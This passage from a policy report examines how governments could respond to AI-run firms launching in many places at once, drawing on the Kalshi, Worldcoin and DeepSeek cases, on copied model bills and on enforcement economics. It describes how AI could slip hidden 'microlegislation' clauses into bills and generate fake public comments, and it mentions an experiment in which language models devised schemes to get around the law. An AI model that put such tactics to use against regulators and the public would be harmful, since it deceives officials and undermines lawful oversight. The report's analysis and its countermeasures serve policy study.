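The criminal charges probably drove Kalshi out of Utah when a fine could not have. This fits Pollman and Barry's observation that few executives will risk prison to challenge a law. But Kalshi gave another reason, saying it left once it was clear that a federal judge would not immediately stop the state. Both reasons may have mattered, because the threat of prison became much more serious when no court was going to block the prosecution. Criminal charges might have worked in New Jersey in 2025 if there had been no injunction there. Such charges would be a weaker threat to an AI-run firm with no accountable human.

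Kalshi had more than 177,000 users in Utah, about one resident in twenty. Users in Virginia and New York had helped Uber by writing to officials, but Kalshi's users did not keep it in Utah. They could still close their positions and withdraw their money when it left. Brown's office is still trying to make Kalshi give up its Utah profits. If other states did the same and won, Kalshi would benefit much less from the money it earned during the delay.

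### The federal regulator takes a side

Kalshi's argument depends partly on the CFTC, which under President Trump agrees that it alone regulates these contracts. *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (Vladeck, 2026) reports that the CFTC sued Utah in October, a day before the state brought its charges. The agency has also pressed the exchanges it oversees to ease their geographic restrictions, according to *Kalshi Loses Maryland Sports-Betting Appeal in Split Ruling* (The Defiant, 2026). Kalshi's federal regulator therefore wants it open in more places, while state prosecutors may charge its founders if it reopens.

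A future administration could reverse the CFTC's position. Gouker points out that the agency has held a different view before and might again. For a firm that relies on one agency's support, a presidential election is a predictable risk.

The Supreme Court could settle much of the dispute sooner. On 2 September, New Jersey asked it to take the case, according to NPR's *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future* (2026). Ohio led 38 other states and the District of Columbia in support, according to Tupikova's *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court* (2026). Few disputes over a local launch would bring 39 states together, but Kalshi had entered all of them on the same legal theory, so they had the same opponent and the same legal question.

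In early November three petitions were pending, and Vladeck expected the court to intervene, perhaps in its current term. A ruling might still leave part of the dispute open. Garman warns in *The Preemption Gap In Prediction Market High Court Petitions* that, under one of the petitions, the court could not decide whether the statute expressly displaces state law, as opposed to doing so by implication.

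Tribal land raises a separate problem. In September, another panel of the western appeals court ruled for two California tribes under a different federal statute, the Indian Gaming Regulatory Act. *Ninth Circuit Says Kalshi's Sports Contracts Are Class III Gaming* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the judges put Kalshi's contracts in the act's Class III, which includes casino games. Because the act is itself federal law, arguing that federal law overrides state law doesn't help much against it.

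Kalshi and its rivals have begun to prepare for a loss. For two years they said that fifty sets of state rules would be unworkable. But in late November their trade group welcomed a New York bill that would regulate prediction markets and add a 10% surcharge on their trading-fee revenue there (Gouker 2026, *Can Prediction Markets Thread The Needle On State Taxation And Regulation?*). New York's licensed sports betting companies pay a 51% tax, so the exchanges would still have a large tax advantage.

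### Worldcoin's suspensions

Worldcoin had no single legal theory to protect it. It launched its digital currency on 24 July 2023 and expanded its iris scanning to 35 cities in about 20 countries. A metal sphere called an orb photographed people's irises, and most of them received some of the currency in return. Worldcoin did not offer the currency in the United States, the most valuable market, where its legal status was doubtful.

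Privacy regulators objected to the collection of biometric data and to paying people for it. The table shows the number of days from the July launch to four of the main orders.

| Place | Date of order | Days after launch | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 2 August 2023 | 9 | Police seized equipment, and in May 2025 a court ordered Worldcoin to delete the data |
| Spain | 6 March 2024 | 226 | A court refused to lift the order, and Worldcoin later agreed to stay out until the end of 2024 or a ruling by its lead European regulator |
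| Portugal | 26 March 2024 | 246 | Scanning stopped for an initial 90 days, after more than 300,000 people had signed up |
| Hong Kong | 22 May 2024 | 303 | Scanning ended, after 8,302 people had taken part |

These figures make the regulators look somewhat faster than they were, because Worldcoin had been scanning people in trials before the official launch. Kenya's data protection office told it to stop in May 2023, but it stopped only in August, when the interior ministry, which controls the police, stepped in. The nine days in the table are the time from a well-publicised launch to an order that Worldcoin obeyed.

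Portugal issued its order 20 days after Spain, which suggests that regulators learn from one another, and can copy the first government to respond, even when a firm launches everywhere at once. Spain's order had by then survived a court challenge. Portugal had also received complaints of its own, however, so it may have acted anyway.

Under European law, the privacy regulator in the member state where a company has its main European office normally handles cases for the whole EU. Regulators in other countries may have to wait for its decision. Worldcoin's main European office was in Bavaria. Spain had to use an emergency power that lasts no more than three months, and the Bavarian regulator did not issue its decision until December 2024, almost 17 months after the launch. It told Worldcoin to change how it deleted people's data but did not ban the project.

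None of the orders stopped Worldcoin worldwide. It had scanned about two million people before the launch and almost seven million by October 2024, when it shortened its name to World. It fully launched in the United States in May 2025, after the government there had become friendlier to digital currencies. The suspensions worked locally because police could find the orbs and operators that scanning required.

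### DeepSeek's blocks

DeepSeek had no shops, staff or equipment in most of the countries where people used it. It released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and a week later its free app was the most downloaded on Apple's US App Store. Most of the governments that acted in the following weeks only banned the app from government devices, but Italy and South Korea went further.

Italy's privacy regulator asked DeepSeek on 28 January what personal data it collected and where it stored that data. The app disappeared from the Italian app stores the next day. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January, ten days after the release of R1, the regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data.

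The same regulator had taken about four months to act against ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. By 2025 it had worked out which questions to ask a chatbot company and which legal powers to use. A firm that launches everywhere at once gives governments no earlier launches of its own to study, but they can still learn from similar firms. The first AI-run firm to do this might have several months before the first order against it, while the tenth might have only a week.

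Because DeepSeek had no office in the EU, each member state could act against it separately. The rule that gives one regulator the lead applies only to companies with an EU office. A firm that avoids a local presence to escape one regulator may have to deal with regulators in all 27 member states.

In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app on 15 February, 26 days after it released R1. It did so on the regulator's advice, after admitting that it had not paid enough attention to Korean privacy law. It changed its privacy policy, and the app returned to the Korean stores on 28 April.

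Both measures left several ways to use DeepSeek. Koreans who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could use the website. In Italy, at least at first, installed copies of the app also worked and many people could still open the website. DeepSeek had also published the model itself for anyone to download. Within days, Microsoft and other companies were offering it on their own computers, which DeepSeek did not control and an order against DeepSeek would not cover.

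Italy could therefore do little to remove the technology, but it could make the company's own app hard to get. If other people run copies of a firm's software, the software stays available after a ban, but the firm earns nothing from those copies. DeepSeek was giving its chatbot away, so an AI-run firm that needs paying customers would lose much more from the same order.

### Response times compared

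| | Kalshi | Worldcoin | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order after launch | About 2 months | 9 days | 10 days |
| Time to an actual stop | 22 months in Utah, and still open in most states | 9 to 303 days in the four places above | 9 days in Italy's app stores and 26 in South Korea's, with the website still open |
| Gained meanwhile | A $40 billion valuation and $18.2 million in fees on one day | From about 2 million to almost 7 million people scanned by October 2024 | Millions of users, but little revenue from a free app |
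| Did one ruling settle many places? | Not yet, though the Supreme Court could | Partly, through the Bavarian regulator | No |

The first row gives little support to the idea that governments are too slow to notice a simultaneous launch. But all three launches were famous. A dull business that opened quietly in a thousand towns might go unnoticed for much longer, though it would also grow more slowly. The figures also reflect only the governments that acted fastest, and most countries never acted against Worldcoin or DeepSeek.

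The delay between an order and an actual stop varied far more. Worldcoin usually obeyed an order within days, if only because officials could seize its equipment. DeepSeek's app quickly disappeared from app stores in two countries because Apple and Google run those stores. Kalshi kept operating the longest, even though its people, offices and bank accounts in the United States made it easier to reach than DeepSeek. In New Jersey, a court order protected it from the state, and the other two firms had no comparable protection.

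Opening everywhere at once also helped Kalshi become large enough to pay for litigation in more than 20 states and to attract investors who expected it to win. If it had started with sports contracts in New Jersey alone, it might have had the same legal argument but much less money to defend it. However, Uber reached a similar position by expanding in stages, so a company does not have to launch everywhere at once to become hard to remove.

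### One legal theory or thousands of loopholes

Kalshi needed only one federal statute. Its argument was the same in every state, so it could reuse its legal work, advertise nationally and offer the same product everywhere. It could also take the states to federal court before they had finished preparing their own cases. A firm that used a different loophole in each of thousands of local codes would need a slightly different business in each town, and would get none of these advantages.

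The drawback of a broad argument is that it can fail everywhere at once. In an invented example, one firm relies on a separate local gap in each of 1,000 towns, and each gap has a 70% chance of surviving. Another relies on a single federal argument with the same 70% chance. Each firm keeps 700 towns on average. If the local gaps are unrelated, the first firm will almost certainly keep between 650 and 750 towns, while the second will keep all 1,000 or none.

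Whether 700 towns or a 70% chance of the whole country is better depends on the business. A delivery app or a cleaning service can make money in 700 towns without the other 300. An exchange needs many buyers and sellers on the same contract, so it gains far more from being open everywhere. Investors who back many risky companies may prefer the 70% chance, but a small firm that borrows to grow probably wouldn't.

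Local gaps are rarely as independent as the example assumes. Many towns copy the same model ordinance, and a state legislature can close a gap in all its towns with one statute. A firm that relies on a single federal argument also may not have to close everywhere when that argument fails. Kalshi has lost in three appeals courts and is still open in most of the states they cover, because each state has to enforce its own law. A Supreme Court ruling against Kalshi would make enforcement cases much easier to win, but the states would still have to bring them if Kalshi fought on.

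A firm could also combine the two by opening under a broad federal argument and having software look for a local fallback in each state in case that argument fails. Kalshi's recent support for state regulation is a slower version of this, negotiated by people. AI would make it much cheaper to prepare fifty fallbacks in advance, though there may be none in a state like Utah, which bans gambling outright.

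AI might help most in finding the broad argument, by searching federal statutes for a definition wide enough to cover a business that states now regulate. But Kalshi also had to become a designated exchange before it could use the definition of a swap, and it had held that designation for about five years when it sold its first sports contract. An AI-run firm that found a similar definition might also have to apply for a federal licence before relying on it, and the agency would then know about its business before any state did.

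## Drafting model bills and getting them passed

A firm that depends on a legal gap can lose its business when a government closes the gap, so it may want a statute that plainly permits what it does. Uber got such statutes with the help of hundreds of lobbyists, and wrote or co-wrote the first drafts of some of them. Software can now write a first draft in minutes, but legislators still have to pass the bill, and software can't change their calendars.

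### From template to statute

In an American state, a model bill usually goes through six steps on its way from template to law.

| Step | What happens | What AI speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Template | A company, industry group or think tank writes the bill | Nearly all of it, apart from checking |
| Local adaptation | Somebody fits the text to the state's existing definitions and drafting style | Nearly all of it, apart from checking |
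| Sponsor | A legislator agrees to introduce the bill | The search for likely sponsors, but not their decision |
| Committee | Members hold hearings, amend the bill and decide whether it goes further | Testimony and replies to amendments, but not the hearing dates |
| Votes | Both chambers pass the same text (Nebraska has only one) | Almost nothing |
| Signature | The governor signs or vetoes the bill | Nothing |

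A bill can fail at any of the last four steps. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), mentions a Virginia bill on discrimination by AI systems that the legislature passed but the governor vetoed. Colorado enacted such a law in May 2024, then delayed it until at least June 2026.

### Ten thousand copied bills

Model bills spread widely long before language models could write them. *You elected them to write new laws* (2019) reports an investigation that the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, carried out over two years with two newspapers, USA Today and The Arizona Republic. The reporters found at least 10,000 bills that legislators had copied almost entirely from model bills over eight years. More than 2,100 of them became law. The two newspapers had collected known model bills and used software to compare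 their wording with nearly a million bills from the fifty states and Congress. The comparison ran for months on the equivalent of 150 computers.

The software recognised only matching text, so it missed bills that used a model bill's idea in different words, and the real number was higher. In a separate analysis, the Center found tens of thousands of bills that shared identical phrases and traced the source of the wording in dozens of them.

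A new firm would probably get fewer than one in five of its bills passed. The copied bills included popular measures, such as tougher penalties for human trafficking, and many came from groups that had spent years getting to know legislators. Some campaigns did much worse than the average. Legislators in 19 states debated 93 nearly identical school voucher proposals, which became law in five of those states.

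The closest example to an AI-run firm is Airbnb, which supported the Goldwater Institute, an Arizona think tank that promoted bills in four states to strike down local limits on short-term rentals. One such state law can override the rules of every city in the state, as preemption did for ride-hailing.

Legislators were often glad to have a finished text and didn't always ask who had written it. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania legislator, put his name to 72 copied bills. He said he had no way of knowing their origin, because the memos colleagues sent to find co-sponsors left out the bill's text and its author. Reporters interviewed more than fifty sponsors, and half knew they had used a model bill.

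Getting a model bill passed also depended on relationships with legislators. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, a political scientist, had studied the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an industry-supported group that writes model bills. He told the reporters that ALEC approaches legislators when they are first elected and stays in touch through yearly events. Progressive groups also had model bills, but they had invested less in relationships and had less success. Republicans controlled most state legislatures in those years, which must explain part of the difference.

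### Small changes that few people notice

A firm may only need to add a few words to an existing bill. Suppose a state is about to pass a 200-page bill that requires a licence for "any business that arranges house cleaning". A lobbyist suggests adding "at a price it sets". A company that lets its cleaners choose their own prices would then not need a licence, and few people reading the bill would notice the change.

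Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, argued in *How AI Could Write Our Laws* (2023) that AI would make such changes much easier to find and insert into bills. They borrow the term "microlegislation" from the political scientist Amy McKay, who studied 564 Senate committee amendments to the 2009 health care bill, along with the positions and donations of 866 lobbying groups. McKay found cases where lobbyists' comments had directly become amendments. An amendment was more likely to pass if the groups behind it had given money to senators on the committee.

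Schneier and Sanders describe an automated system with three parts:

1. A language model proposes a huge number of small changes and predicts whether a human reader would see that they matter.
2. An economic model estimates how much each change is worth to the client.
3. A model of the political network works out whom to approach, and whether a donation, a news story or an ally's support is most likely to win them over.

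They thought existing tools could handle all three parts, but considered the second harder than the first because it requires software to turn legal wording into figures that an economic model can use. FiscalNote, whose clients include government agencies, now sells a platform that does some of this work by helping to draft bills and forecasting whether they will pass, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used* (2026).

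Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that AI can't supply access to legislators or money for campaigns, so it would mostly help people who already have influence. By coordinating the effort, software could let a single donor have influence in many places, because a seat in a state or local legislature can cost tens of thousands of dollars to win rather than millions. A rich AI-run firm could lobby in fifty states with a staff that now covers five, but a poor one would have nobody to propose its amendments, however good they were.

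Their later work focuses more on legislators' own use of AI. *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) cites research showing that legislatures with fewer resources borrow the most text from other states and from lobbyists. It compares a single AI tool to several extra staff members. This could weaken the model bill, because free drafting is part of what lobbyists offer, and a legislator with a good AI tool needs it less. But they warn that the tools could also help people craft loopholes for private interests. *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) considers software that learns a citizen's views and acts on them in politics. They think it could make government more representative if it doesn't erode people's democratic instincts.

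Other experts think AI drafting is less new. In McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, law professor Ryan Calo points out that senior staff and then legislators check a first draft, whoever wrote it. Cary Coglianese, who teaches law and political science, told McQue that language models lack the policy judgment that good legislation needs. These are good reasons not to panic about AI drafts in general, but they don't fully answer the argument about microlegislation, which assumes that checks fail when legislators are in a hurry. In February 2026, the Kansas House voted on 113 bills in two days, according to KMUW's *Some Kansas lawmakers use AI chatbots in the Statehouse* (2026). Stephanie Sawyer Clayton, a member who reads the testimony herself, thinks many colleagues use chatbots because they don't have time to read it. To address this problem, Schneier and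 Sanders want narrower bills, more time between amendments and votes, and fuller disclosure by lobbyists.

### Laws that AI has helped to write

The Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed the first known law written entirely by AI in October 2023. Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor, asked ChatGPT, in a 49-word prompt, for an ordinance to stop the city charging residents to replace stolen water meters. ChatGPT produced the full proposal in seconds, and Rosário submitted it without changing a word or telling anyone where it came from. All 36 members of the council approved it (Jeantet and Savarese, 2023, *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer*).

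Rosário believed that the council wouldn't even have voted on the proposal if he had revealed its author. Sanders and Schneier doubt that disclosure would have changed the result. Either way, the ordinance had an elected sponsor and a purpose that hardly anyone would oppose, while a stranger's bill to legalise an unlicensed taxi service would have neither.

American legislators also began experimenting with AI in drafting bills in 2023. Bill Kramer of MultiState, which tracks state policy, told KJZZ (2024) that most bills written with AI by mid-2024 had been a "gimmick" to attract press coverage. Alexander Kolodin's Arizona law on political deepfakes, which he partly drafted with ChatGPT, was more substantial, though it set no civil or criminal penalties.

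Legislators' use of AI became more routine in 2026. Hult (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern* that one South Dakota legislator runs all his bill drafts through the chatbot Grok and that another has asked it for first drafts. A third, the lawyer Amber Hulse, had two days to find out how other states treat people who fail to report a suicide threat. She used AI summaries to work out where to look, and her research shaped amendments to a colleague's bill.

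That bill failed for policy reasons. A House committee rejected a property tax bill whose sponsor was "astounded" by how much Grok had improved it. Another tax bill, whose sponsor had used AI a little, became part of a compromise with the governor's office that didn't win over the state Senate. Many bills fail, so these three prove little, but better wording wasn't enough to get them passed.

Legislators can also use AI to find and adapt laws from other states without a lobbyist. Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator, told McQue that she used language models to see how other states protect the data they hold on people. She found a California law this way and introduced a bill based on it. Vermont's legislators have no paid staff of their own, which makes such help more valuable to them.

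Who or what drafted a statute normally doesn't affect its validity. Federal regulations are more vulnerable to challenge over the use of AI because judges review an agency's reasons for making a rule. Former officials have warned that courts may overturn rules that agencies made with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). In California, state Assembly member Maggy Krell planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 that would invalidate any law if AI had replaced human decisions in making it. The amendment would need a two-thirds vote in both houses and then approval by voters. Krell did not explain how anyone would determine whether AI had made the decisions. Legislators could still use AI for research and drafting, so a firm's AI-written template would probably be acceptable as long as a human sponsor chose to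 introduce it.

The United Arab Emirates has a much more ambitious plan for an AI system that would connect the country's laws with court rulings and public services, look for gaps and suggest changes. The cabinet approved the system in April 2025, and Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* announced that it would make lawmaking up to 70% faster. The government was still developing it in November 2026 and hoped to offer it to public bodies and legislators the following year, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026). Specialists are to review its drafts. Under the government's January 2026 white paper, people stay in charge of every critical decision, according to UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime* reports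 that the white paper also puts clear and coherent law ahead of speed.

Even if the system reaches its target, an American legislature using the same software would probably save much less time. The UAE's Federal National Council can advise on laws but not block them, so there are fewer votes to wait for. The government could also already move quickly. It had updated 90% of federal legislation before the system was ready, according to the UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026).

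### One template in fifty states

Faster drafting may save little time, as an example with invented numbers shows. A firm launches across the United States on 1 July 2027 and wants every state to pass its model bill. A lawyer needs forty hours to adapt the template for each state, or 2,000 hours for all fifty, so ten lawyers would finish in five weeks. Software does the same work in an afternoon, which saves the firm about five weeks.

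By July most state legislatures have adjourned until January 2028. The ten lawyers would have finished drafting in early August, about five months before the next sessions. At $500 an hour, using AI saves the firm $1 million but no time in those states. Texas, Nevada, Montana and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so the firm must wait there until early 2029 unless the governor calls a special session.

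Speed would matter more if the firm launched in January, a few weeks before the deadline for introducing bills, or if a committee wanted a new version by the next morning. It would also matter more in city councils, most of which meet all year, but a firm that needs a thousand councils to act would have to find a sponsor in each one.

If the firm found a sponsor in all fifty states and its bills passed as often as the copied bills in the 2019 investigation, about ten would become law. Curl and Rozenshtein's LawAI figures, taken from MultiState's count, show that state legislators introduced over 1,200 bills about AI in 2025 and enacted almost 150, or roughly one in eight. At that rate, the firm would get about six laws. A bill to help an unknown company might do worse, because legislators were eager to address AI.

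The number of AI bills had nearly doubled in a year. If AI makes drafting so easy that the number doubles again, legislatures won't necessarily pass twice as many. The Kansas votes show that a chamber can vote very quickly once its leaders put bills on the agenda. Getting a bill onto the agenda and finding a majority for it is much harder, and every extra bill competes for the same slots.

Passing a bill can take more than one session. California's Senate Bill 574, which concerns lawyers' use of AI, was introduced on 20 February 2025 and reached the second chamber on 29 January 2026, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 574*. ComplexDiscovery reported that the Assembly then rewrote the bill and had until 31 August to pass it. New California laws generally take effect on the following 1 January, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy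 Developments*, so even if SB 574 passed on time, it would normally take effect more than 22 months after its introduction. Rewriting is also a risk for a firm with a model bill, because a single added condition could make the law useless to the firm.

The fastest human campaigns took years. Right to Try, a bill to give dying patients access to experimental drugs, passed in 41 states in about four years. The Goldwater Institute promoted it, and its backers had tested its appealing name on focus groups. Ride-hailing laws spread from one state to 48 in about three years. Writing the bills can only have taken a small part of that time. Governments took between nine days and ten months to stop Worldcoin and DeepSeek, so an AI-run firm would usually need some other protection, such as Kalshi's injunction, while it waited for a statute.

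During that wait, thousands of Uber's customers wrote to officials, and a firm without loyal customers might use software to imitate them. In 2025 the air pollution authority for the Los Angeles area considered phasing out gas-powered appliances. More than 20,000 comments against the plan came through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-powered advocacy software, according to Government Technology. The board rejected the plan 7 to 5, Planning Magazine reports. According to an account in CleanTechnica (2026) from groups that want an investigation, staff contacted a sample of the supposed writers, and at least three said they had not written to the agency or did not know about the message. Nobody knows how many of the comments were false, or whether they changed anyone's vote. Generated comments should have less effect where officials don't base decisions on the number of comments. Marcum and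 Paine, who both used to handle public comments for the federal government, note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the law doesn't require federal agencies to consider the volume of comments. Calo worries that agencies will begin to ignore comments altogether, including those from people a rule really affects.

### Detecting copied text and hidden clauses

AI also helps people trace where a bill came from. In 2019 it took more than thirty reporters to identify copied bills across the country, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Kansas Representative Nick Hoheisel now does this on a small scale by pasting part of a bill into a chatbot and asking which other states have the same language. He urges others to double- and triple-check their work, because the chatbots have given him false information, especially about court cases.

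A firm could try to avoid detection by having software reword its template for every state. The 2019 method would have missed such versions, but newer search tools compare meaning as well as wording, so rewording offers less protection than it used to. Rewording also works against a firm that wants uniform law so it can offer the same service everywhere, because courts may interpret each state's text differently.

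Someone still has to search for copied bill language. The Center built a public tool that showed whether a bill's language had appeared in other states, according to the National Press Foundation's *Tracking Copycat Bills*. But the Center closed in 2025 and dissolved in July 2026, and its website is now an archive.

Hidden clauses are harder to find than copied ones. Sanders and Schneier suggest that an AI reviewer could spot inconsistencies, such as a disaster missing from one of the repeated lists in an insurance bill. A legislator could also ask a model which businesses an amendment would exempt, or have it check the whole draft for loopholes. In the experiment with flaws planted in statutes, the best model from spring 2025 found only about one in ten. Newer models probably do better, but if one found no flaws in a bill, that wouldn't prove the bill was safe.

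Many legislatures also have professional drafting staff. In South Dakota, no bill can go forward until the Legislative Research Council's lawyers have reviewed it. John McCullough, who runs the council, doesn't trust AI to judge whether a bill conflicts with existing law. He told Hult that an AI tool had cited a South Dakota statute that didn't exist, then attributed it to North Dakota, where it didn't exist either. The Kansas legislature's head of technology, Altaf Uddin, opposes AI drafting because one added or missing "not" can change what a bill means.

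Staff review also has gaps. The office that drafts bills for Pennsylvania's legislature often copies from model bills and lets the legislator decide whether to use them. Priestley says policy staff worry that a lobbyist could give AI-written text directly to a committee chair, and that it could become law without any lawyer reading it. She knows of no case where this has happened.

Exposing a copied bill does not necessarily stop it. Almost all the sponsors reporters interviewed in 2019 defended copying or had no opinion about it. After seeing the list of his 72 bills, Murt said he would reconsider his support for two.

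## How governments can respond to many launches at once

A firm that opens in a thousand cities at once doesn't give any one city more work. Each city that discovers an unlicensed cleaning app has one firm to investigate, and all thousand can investigate at the same time. They can't copy a neighbour that dealt with the app last year, but they may soon be able to copy whichever city acts first. When Spain acted against Worldcoin, Portugal followed within three weeks.

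Courts and agencies that serve many towns are in a worse position. A state licensing board or attorney general's office may get complaints from several hundred towns in the same week, with no extra staff to handle them.

### When cases arrive faster than an agency can close them

Suppose a state agency closes ten cases a month, and fifteen new companies start breaking its rules each month. The backlog grows by five each month, so after a year sixty cases are waiting. If the agency takes them in order, a company that appears then can trade for six months before anyone opens its file.

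Now suppose one owner controls twelve of every fifteen companies. The agency stops its other work and spends three months on a case against the owner. Another 45 companies appear in that time, and the backlog reaches 105. Then a court issues an order binding the owner and all of the owner's companies. The order resolves 84 of the waiting cases and leaves only three new ones a month, so the agency clears the remaining 21 in another three months. If it had kept working through the companies one by one, it would have had 90 cases waiting by then.

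The order helps only if the agency can prove who the owner is and the owner obeys. If the owner pays 200 strangers to front the companies, the agency sees 200 unrelated businesses. This is a practical reason for requiring an accountable human with real control over each company.

Closing a case may not stop the firm either, because it can change its conduct slightly and carry on. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models this as a game between a regulator and a firm. When the regulator detects and punishes a violation, the firm can pay to redesign it, and the regulator then has to detect the new version. If penalties are capped, the game can settle into one of three outcomes: the firm obeys from the start, breaks the rule until the regulator recognises the violation, or keeps redesigning the violation.

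A hypothetical example shows why better monitoring can fail. A firm earns $50,000 a month from a forbidden practice and can redesign it for $100,000. If the agency takes six months to recognise each version, each redesign brings in $300,000, so the firm continues. If the agency buys software that cuts the time to three months, each version still brings in $150,000, so redesigning remains profitable. The agency now has four cases a year instead of two, but customers are no better off because the firm is always running some version. Leaving fines aside, the firm stops only if the agency recognises each version in less than two months. If AI cuts the cost of a redesign to $20,000, that limit falls to about twelve days.

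Jin and colleagues conclude that a modest investment in AI monitoring can produce congestion rather than deterrence. This is a theoretical result, not a finding about any real agency. They also point out that if people must review whatever the software flags, its false alarms matter as much as its detections. For example, suppose 300 of a state's 10,000 small companies are breaking a rule, and staff can review 200 flagged companies a month. One tool flags 270 of the offenders along with 1,080 honest companies. A more cautious tool flags 180 offenders and 60 honest companies. In the first month, staff would find about 40 offenders with the first tool and 150 with the second, even though the first tool flags more offenders. The first tool would also put many more honest companies through an investigation.

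### What a firm earns before it has to stop

Breaking a rule pays when the profit a firm makes before it has to stop is larger than the penalty it can expect to pay. In symbols, it pays when

m × t > q × min(F, A)

where m is the monthly profit, t is the number of months before the firm stops, q is the chance that it ever has to pay, F is the fine and A is the money that the government can reach. The formula takes the smaller of F and A because a government can't collect more than it can find.

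Suppose a cleaning app earns $4,000 a month in a town by breaking a local rule. The fine is $50,000, and the app has a 50% chance of having to pay it. If the town could collect the full fine, the expected penalty would be $25,000, and breaking the rule would be profitable only if the town took more than six months to act. If the town can collect only $10,000, the expected penalty is $5,000, which the app earns in less than six weeks.

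Raising the fine to $500,000 wouldn't help in the second case, because the town still couldn't collect more than $10,000. Acting faster would help. At this rate of profit, a firm that had to stop after nine days, as Worldcoin did in Kenya, would have earned about $1,200, while one that lasted 22 months, as Kalshi did in Utah, would have earned $88,000. A government can also secure the money in advance, as states do when they require money transmitters to buy a bond, but this only works for firms that apply for permission. A court order to hand over profits is useful because the amount grows the longer the firm operates, but the court still has to be able to reach the money.

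A simultaneous launch mostly lowers q. If 200 of 1,000 towns ever act against the app, it still brings in $3.2 million a month from the other 800.

The formula leaves out the risk of prison, which seems to have mattered to Kalshi's founders. It also leaves out what a firm gains by growing large, such as loyal customers and investors' money, which may be worth far more than the profit.

### Orders that take effect quickly

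Some regulators can act first and hear objections later. In July 2018 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates financial regulators in the EU, banned companies from selling binary options to ordinary investors in every member state. The ban applied to the product, so sellers could not avoid it by forming new companies. By law, it could last only three months at a time, so ESMA renewed it until July 2019, by which time most national regulators had their own permanent bans.

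The first version of the ban also covered some fairly safe products, which ESMA exempted when it renewed the ban in October. By then, honest sellers of those products had lost three months of business. Some brokers also steered customers to affiliated companies outside the EU, where the ban didn't apply.

An order against one company is weaker if its owner can carry on through another. In American federal courts, an injunction also binds the company's officers and agents, and anyone else who knows about the order and actively helps to break it. Courts can treat several companies as one business, as a federal appeals court did in *Delaware Watch Co. v. FTC* (1964) because the same people were running a single watch business through a maze of companies. Shared control, offices and bank accounts all count as evidence that companies are one business.

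An AI-run firm that used the same software, website and owner in every town would leave plenty of such evidence. But gathering it takes time, and a broad order can freeze the money of an honest supplier or investor while the court decides who belongs to the group. Getting consumers' money back is a separate problem, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the Federal Trade Commission, the main national consumer agency, couldn't use its quickest route to court to recover their losses.

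State attorneys general can share the work by investigating together. All fifty states and the District of Columbia did this after Uber hid a 2016 data breach for a year, and Uber paid them $148 million in September 2018. One team can interview witnesses and read documents for every state, and small states benefit from large states' lawyers. But the Uber settlement came ten months after the company disclosed the breach, even though the states didn't seriously disagree about whether it had done wrong. Joint action is harder when some states welcome a business and others oppose it. A firm with a good defence may also settle because it can't afford to fight fifty states.

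Georgetown Law (2026) goes further and proposes making chief executives, managers and investors personally responsible for any unlawful business model they help design, and letting agencies order a company to redesign a harmful product. Several enforcers would coordinate while keeping their own powers. Laws would also require companies to document how they turn policy into code, which would help an agency show that a firm's software broke a rule by design. Investor liability would mean there were still people to pursue when a firm had no managers, but it would probably also deter some investors from lawful new businesses.

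### Judging a scheme by its purpose

A court can sometimes close a loophole without waiting for a legislature, by interpreting a rule according to its purpose. The classic American example is *Gregory v. Helvering*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1935. Evelyn Gregory wanted to take shares out of a company she owned without paying the tax on a dividend. Within six days, she formed a second company, moved the shares into it, had it transfer the shares to her and dissolved it. Each step matched the wording of the rules on company reorganisations. The court held that Congress had meant the rules to cover only real business reorganisations, so she had to pay the tax.

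A firm that forms hundreds of short-lived companies to stay outside a licensing law could lose in court for the same reason. But judges differ on how far they may depart from the text, as the Kalshi rulings show, and in criminal cases American courts tend to resolve real doubt in the defendant's favour. Purpose is also a poor guide for an honest firm planning ahead, because the firm can read a rule's text but has to guess what purpose a judge will find in it.

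Some legislatures have written the principle into tax law through general anti-avoidance rules, which let the authorities cancel a tax advantage even if the taxpayer followed every specific rule. Britain's 2013 rule applies only to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action, which protects ordinary tax planning. An independent panel gives an opinion on each type of case. Its first opinion, in 2017, went against a scheme that rewarded staff with gold bullion. That was four years after the rule was introduced, though the rule may have deterred other schemes in the meantime.

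These rules would be directly relevant to the kind of strategy that language models devised in the Shelter Check experiment. Most licensing and zoning laws have nothing similar, and a narrower rule might suit them better. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, forbids companies from splitting up their services to stay under its size thresholds. A city that licenses only businesses with more than ten cleaners could likewise forbid splitting a business to stay under that limit, without having to judge the purpose of the whole ordinance.

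### Making firms disclose their schemes

Officials can close a gap sooner if someone has to tell them about it. Since 2004 Britain has required the promoters of certain tax schemes to report them to the tax office within days of offering them. The office gives each scheme a reference number, which customers put on their tax returns, so it can see who has used the scheme. The EU has a similar law for cross-border tax arrangements, and its members share the reports, so they can all find out about a loophole reported in one country.

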